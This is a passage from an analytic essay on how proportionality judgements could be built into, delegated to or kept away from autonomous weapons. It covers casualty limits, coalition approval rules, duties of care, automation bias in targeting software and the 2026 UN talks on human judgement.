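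Referring a disputed attack to a person works only if that person can be reached. Armies want autonomous weapons partly for places where the enemy jams radio links, and a weapon that gets no reply must still either attack or hold fire. If it holds fire, its makers have in effect forbidden every disputed attack. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman consider the same policy for human commanders. They find it attractive, but warn that restraint can also do harm by helping an enemy with immoral aims or leaving one's own civilians exposed to attack. They suggest that a state might refrain from doubtful attacks unless its existence is at stake, and in that case act on its best understanding of proportionality.

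This exception would be hard to apply to a machine, which applies only the standard of proportionality its makers gave it. Designers would still have to choose a limit for existential wars, and leaders would have to decide which wars are existential. In October 2023, Israel's leaders believed their war was existential.

The ICRC's *working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) recommends restricting the targets instead, by prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing the others to attack only military objectives "by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, while the former school is one only because the brigade's staff has moved in. A weapon that followed these rules could attack tanks but not the school, and it would never have to determine whether a man with a rifle was a fighter or a farmer.

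The weapon might still find a tank parked outside a block of flats, so somebody would have to judge proportionality. If the army also kept the weapon in open desert or at sea, far from any civilians, there would be very little left to judge. Building in only the agreed rules seems good enough for uses like these. People would still have to decide on every attack on a house, an office or a person, and on most attacks in a city.

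### Letting commanders set the limit

A manufacturer could leave the casualty limit blank and let a commander enter one before each mission, much as leaders have set thresholds for human officers in past wars. The main advantage is that somebody would be responsible for the number. *Box V* (2026), a statement to the UN talks by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, says the draft discussed that March recognised that responsibility cannot pass to machines. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, argues that whoever decided to use an autonomous weapon is a better candidate for blame than the weapon. It concedes that this may seem unfair if the weapon does something that person could not have predicted.

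But a commander can enter a number without judging an attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A commander who enters a limit of 20 on Monday does not know that a family will be beside the target on Thursday. The law requires a judgement about each attack, so she would need to enter separate limits for different targets and keep each mission short. Otherwise she is setting a general policy, and nobody judges the particular attack.

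Under this approach, disagreements between commanders also affect how the weapon behaves. If Adams enters 200 and Baker enters 30, the same drone will treat the same street differently depending on who is on duty. Civilians already face that risk when human officers decide, but Adams could copy her setting to a hundred drones.

Allies who share weapons must also choose how to combine their commanders' decisions. *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI (Dorsey, 2025), mentions that American allies have also used casualty thresholds in coalition operations. Suppose five allied commanders share a fleet of drones and consider an attack on the headquarters that would kill 100 civilians. Between a quarter and a half of the officers who named a limit in the experiment would allow it. If the commanders resemble those officers and decide independently,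 the chance that the attack goes ahead depends mostly on how the alliance combines their decisions.

| Who must approve the attack | Chance it goes ahead if each commander has a 25% chance of approving | Chance if each has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 76% | 97% |
| At least three | 10% | 50% |
| All five | 0.1% | 3% |

If any partner can order the attack, the most permissive one effectively sets the limit for everyone. A veto for each partner would let the strictest one set the limit, and a partner fighting off an invasion might then take its drones back. Separate fleets would not entirely remove the problem, because a strict army could refuse to attack a target and still give the target's location to a permissive ally.

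Companies may also want to set limits. In 2026 the Pentagon had a public dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over restrictions Anthropic wanted to place on military uses of its systems, including their use in fully autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes the dispute as a tension between the civilian governance of AI and states' demand to decide their own security policy.

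A company and a defence department could have this dispute even if they agreed on how many civilian deaths were excessive, because it is also about who should decide. A company probably knows better than its customer how often its model makes mistakes, so its views on reliability deserve weight. It knows much less about the target, and voters can't remove its managers. An elected government has a better claim to decide how its army fights, but this doesn't oblige a company to sell a product for a use it considers dangerous or wrong. One company's refusal may not restrain the army much, however, if several companies sell suitable models and only one has to agree. The most permissive company's terms will then matter most, just as the most permissive commander does in the first row of the table.

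### Duties of care instead of a number

Amichai Cohen, who also replied to the proportionality experiment in the Hebrew report, thinks it is a mistake to look for the right number. On the view he sets out, the treaty's drafters deliberately kept "excessive" vague, and the rule protects civilians mainly by requiring armies to take care. He points out that international courts have convicted very few people of violating proportionality. In those cases somebody had failed to take all necessary precautions, and no court has ever convicted anyone for excessive harm alone.

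The record of convictions is weak evidence for this view, because the crime requires "clearly excessive" harm and prosecutors tend to choose cases they can win. Cohen's list of five duties is more useful, and a machine could help with all five.

The first is to gather intelligence. A commander may attack only after collecting all the information about nearby civilians that a reasonable commander could be expected to collect in the circumstances. A drone could watch the brigade's headquarters continuously for a week and count everyone who went in. But it would need a standard for when it had watched long enough, and Cohen's is again whatever a reasonable commander would do.

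The planning duty requires the commander to do everything she can to prevent or at least minimise harm to civilians. A program could compare thousands of combinations of bomb, direction and time of day, far more than a human planner could. But if the smallest bomb spares five neighbours and leaves half of the staff alive, comparing more options won't settle whether to use it. The program also needs some weight for the neighbours' lives against the military advantage.

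An army must also warn civilians unless this would harm the operation. A machine could easily send the warnings, and it could often judge correctly whether to send them. A warning would defeat an attack on a headquarters, because the people the army wants to kill would leave, but it would not defeat an attack on an ammunition depot whose shells take two days to move. The decision is harder when the army would lose only part of its advantage by giving a warning.

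Cohen would leave the decision to whichever part of the force knows most about the attack's effects on civilians, as far as urgency permits. Taken literally, this could be the weapon, if its camera has just recorded a bus pulling up outside the target, though Cohen presumably had people in mind. Detecting the passengers also doesn't establish how much their lives should count against the value of attacking a brigade's staff.

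The last duty is to investigate. Whenever an attack harms civilians, the force must check independently whether it met the other duties, and hold a quick and transparent inquiry if anyone departed from orders or these principles. A weapon could record every image and calculation, which would be better evidence than an exhausted officer's memory. But the records would help only if investigators could use them to work out why the weapon fired.

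Cohen's approach catches mistakes that a casualty limit misses. Relying on phone data for a house like the Malaka family's in Gaza falls short of the duty to gather intelligence, because a reasonable commander would want to know whether relatives had moved in.

But an army can take great care and still kill far too many people. It could count everyone in a district correctly, choose the least harmful bomb, establish that a warning would ruin the attack, leave the decision to a well-informed general, and then kill 500 civilians to destroy a minor depot. Investigators would find nothing wrong unless they asked whether 500 was too many. So the duties of care can't replace the rule against excessive harm, although they might prevent more deaths than another attempt to define "excessive".

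Experts may also not agree about care any more than they do about numbers. Two officers could disagree about whether two days of watching were enough. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman believe that the requirement to cause no more harm than necessary would considerably protect civilians, but they want further research to check that armies apply it properly.

Courts have decided so few cases about proportionality that Mordechai Kremnitzer proposes guided trials of various situations as a substitute. He also wants experienced commanders to discuss the rule with prosecutors, public defenders and judges. These steps might produce more agreement. Designers could test a weapon on the cases from such trials. The verdicts would deserve more trust than survey answers, because the participants would have heard each other's arguments. A second panel might still reach a different verdict, so it would be worth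 convening one to check.

### How software affects the person who decides

Careful officers increasingly rely on software to find targets and estimate how many civilians an attack would kill. Dorsey accepts that these systems can help to protect civilians, but argues that they can change how a commander reasons about proportionality even though the commander remains formally in charge. She therefore thinks people often underestimate the systems by considering them less worrying than autonomous weapons on the grounds that a person makes the final decision.

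One risk is anchoring. Armies usually estimate the harm while comparing weapons, before the commander decides. If the software predicts eight deaths, her own estimate may stay close to eight even when new information suggests a different figure. Another risk is automation bias, which means trusting a machine's recommendations too readily. Long target lists make this worse because officers may skip some checks to keep up. Commanders who keep following recommendations may also lose the ability to judge proportionality without them. Dorsey's broadest concern is that numerical estimates and thresholds make proportionality look like a calculation, when the law requires a judgement about the particular attack.

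Dorsey supports these claims with reports from recent wars and research on other kinds of decisions, not with measurements of how commanders judge proportionality. The headquarters experiment was too imprecise to settle whether anchors affect officers. Many studies of anchoring use irrelevant numbers, but a commander should take a casualty estimate into account, and goes wrong only if she fails to revise it.

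Software can report probabilities, so Dorsey's further claim that data processing leaves no room for uncertainty is too strong. Software could estimate how likely it is that families are sheltering in the cellar beside the brigade's headquarters, and two officers who saw that figure would have one less thing to disagree about. Software that shows only a green or red light is harder to defend, because somebody has already decided how many deaths the target is worth and the commander can't see what they decided.

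Even good software doesn't help an officer who has no time to think. Suppose a system proposes 250 targets a day. Spending half an hour on each would take 125 hours, the full working day of about 16 officers. Some Israeli officers said they spent 20 seconds on a name. At that rate, one officer could approve all 250 in less than an hour and a half. In both cases, the army could truthfully say that a person had approved every attack.

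### What the rules say about human judgement

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The appropriate level can depend on the weapon and on where an army uses it.

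Some flexibility is reasonable. *Warfare* gives the example of the US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. People can supervise it but can't react nearly as fast as it does, so the important judgement is the captain's decision to switch it on. That decision may be enough at sea, with a missile approaching. Relying on a single decision at the start would be much harder to justify if an army used a similar weapon against people in a town. The directive's wording applies to both cases, and somebody has to decide what is "appropriate" in each, just as somebody has to decide what is "excessive" under the treaty.

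Diplomats have had the same difficulty. In September 2025, delegates at the UN talks were debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026, the draft listed specific measures for exercising that judgement and required that people be able to predict, trace and explain how a weapon works. An ICRC working paper (2026) supported both provisions.

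The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 5 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report affirms the need for human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and other states had insisted on changes, and the final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the United States wanted flexibility over how people exercise judgement.

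These cuts matter because a commander who can't predict a weapon's behaviour can't judge well what it will do. The chair of the talks told delegates a few days later that the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. Taking that requirement seriously would preserve part of what states removed.

States already interpret the report differently. In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the report's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and don't require constant, direct control. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that human control is important but that each state should choose its form. Austria warned that many different national approaches could undermine the law.

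The treaty's review conference did not resolve this disagreement. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had supported a call to negotiate an instrument.

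About 100 states at the conference wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the conference's president said the new process would help determine which autonomous weapons states should ban and which they should regulate. Until states agree on new rules, the existing laws of war apply, and each state decides for itself how much human judgement those laws require.

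### Whose judgement?

Public opinion gives some support to keeping people involved. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous system was rated lowest in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

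The survey also asked whether people objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. Those who did were less likely to accept the autonomous system (standardised coefficient −0.17), but their overall support for the six uses was almost the same as other people's (−0.02). Believing that AI benefits society was a much stronger predictor of support, even for the autonomous system (0.74). The researchers had not planned the separate analysis of the autonomous system in advance, so its results need confirmation.

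If the result holds, there is principled opposition to a weapon that attacks by itself, but it doesn't seem to extend to software that suggests targets to an officer, who may then have 20 seconds to consider each one. Jungherr and colleagues note that opposition might also be stronger to an offensive weapon than to the defensive one in their survey. The survey's description of the weapon also didn't mention civilians.

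Letting each state choose its own standard would still leave a great deal of disagreement within states. In one survey, only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. The survey measured attitudes to technology, not casualty limits, but officers in the same army also disagreed widely about casualty limits.

Requiring human judgement doesn't settle that disagreement. Suppose Adams and Baker each have an afternoon to consider the attack on the headquarters, with good intelligence, a legal adviser and software they understand. Both would satisfy any sensible version of the requirement, but Adams would still order the attack, which would kill 100 civilians, and Baker would still refuse.

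The requirement could also rule out approving targets in 20 seconds, or releasing a weapon whose effects nobody can predict. It could keep someone in a position to notice children's clothes on the roof of a supposed barracks, and to answer for the attack afterwards. To do this, it would have to specify who judges, what information they need, how much time they get and who reviews their decision, none of which is specified by "appropriate" or "context-appropriate".

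None of this would make Adams and Baker decide alike. If their army wants them to, it will have to give them the same limit, and someone will have to choose a number from 30 to 200.
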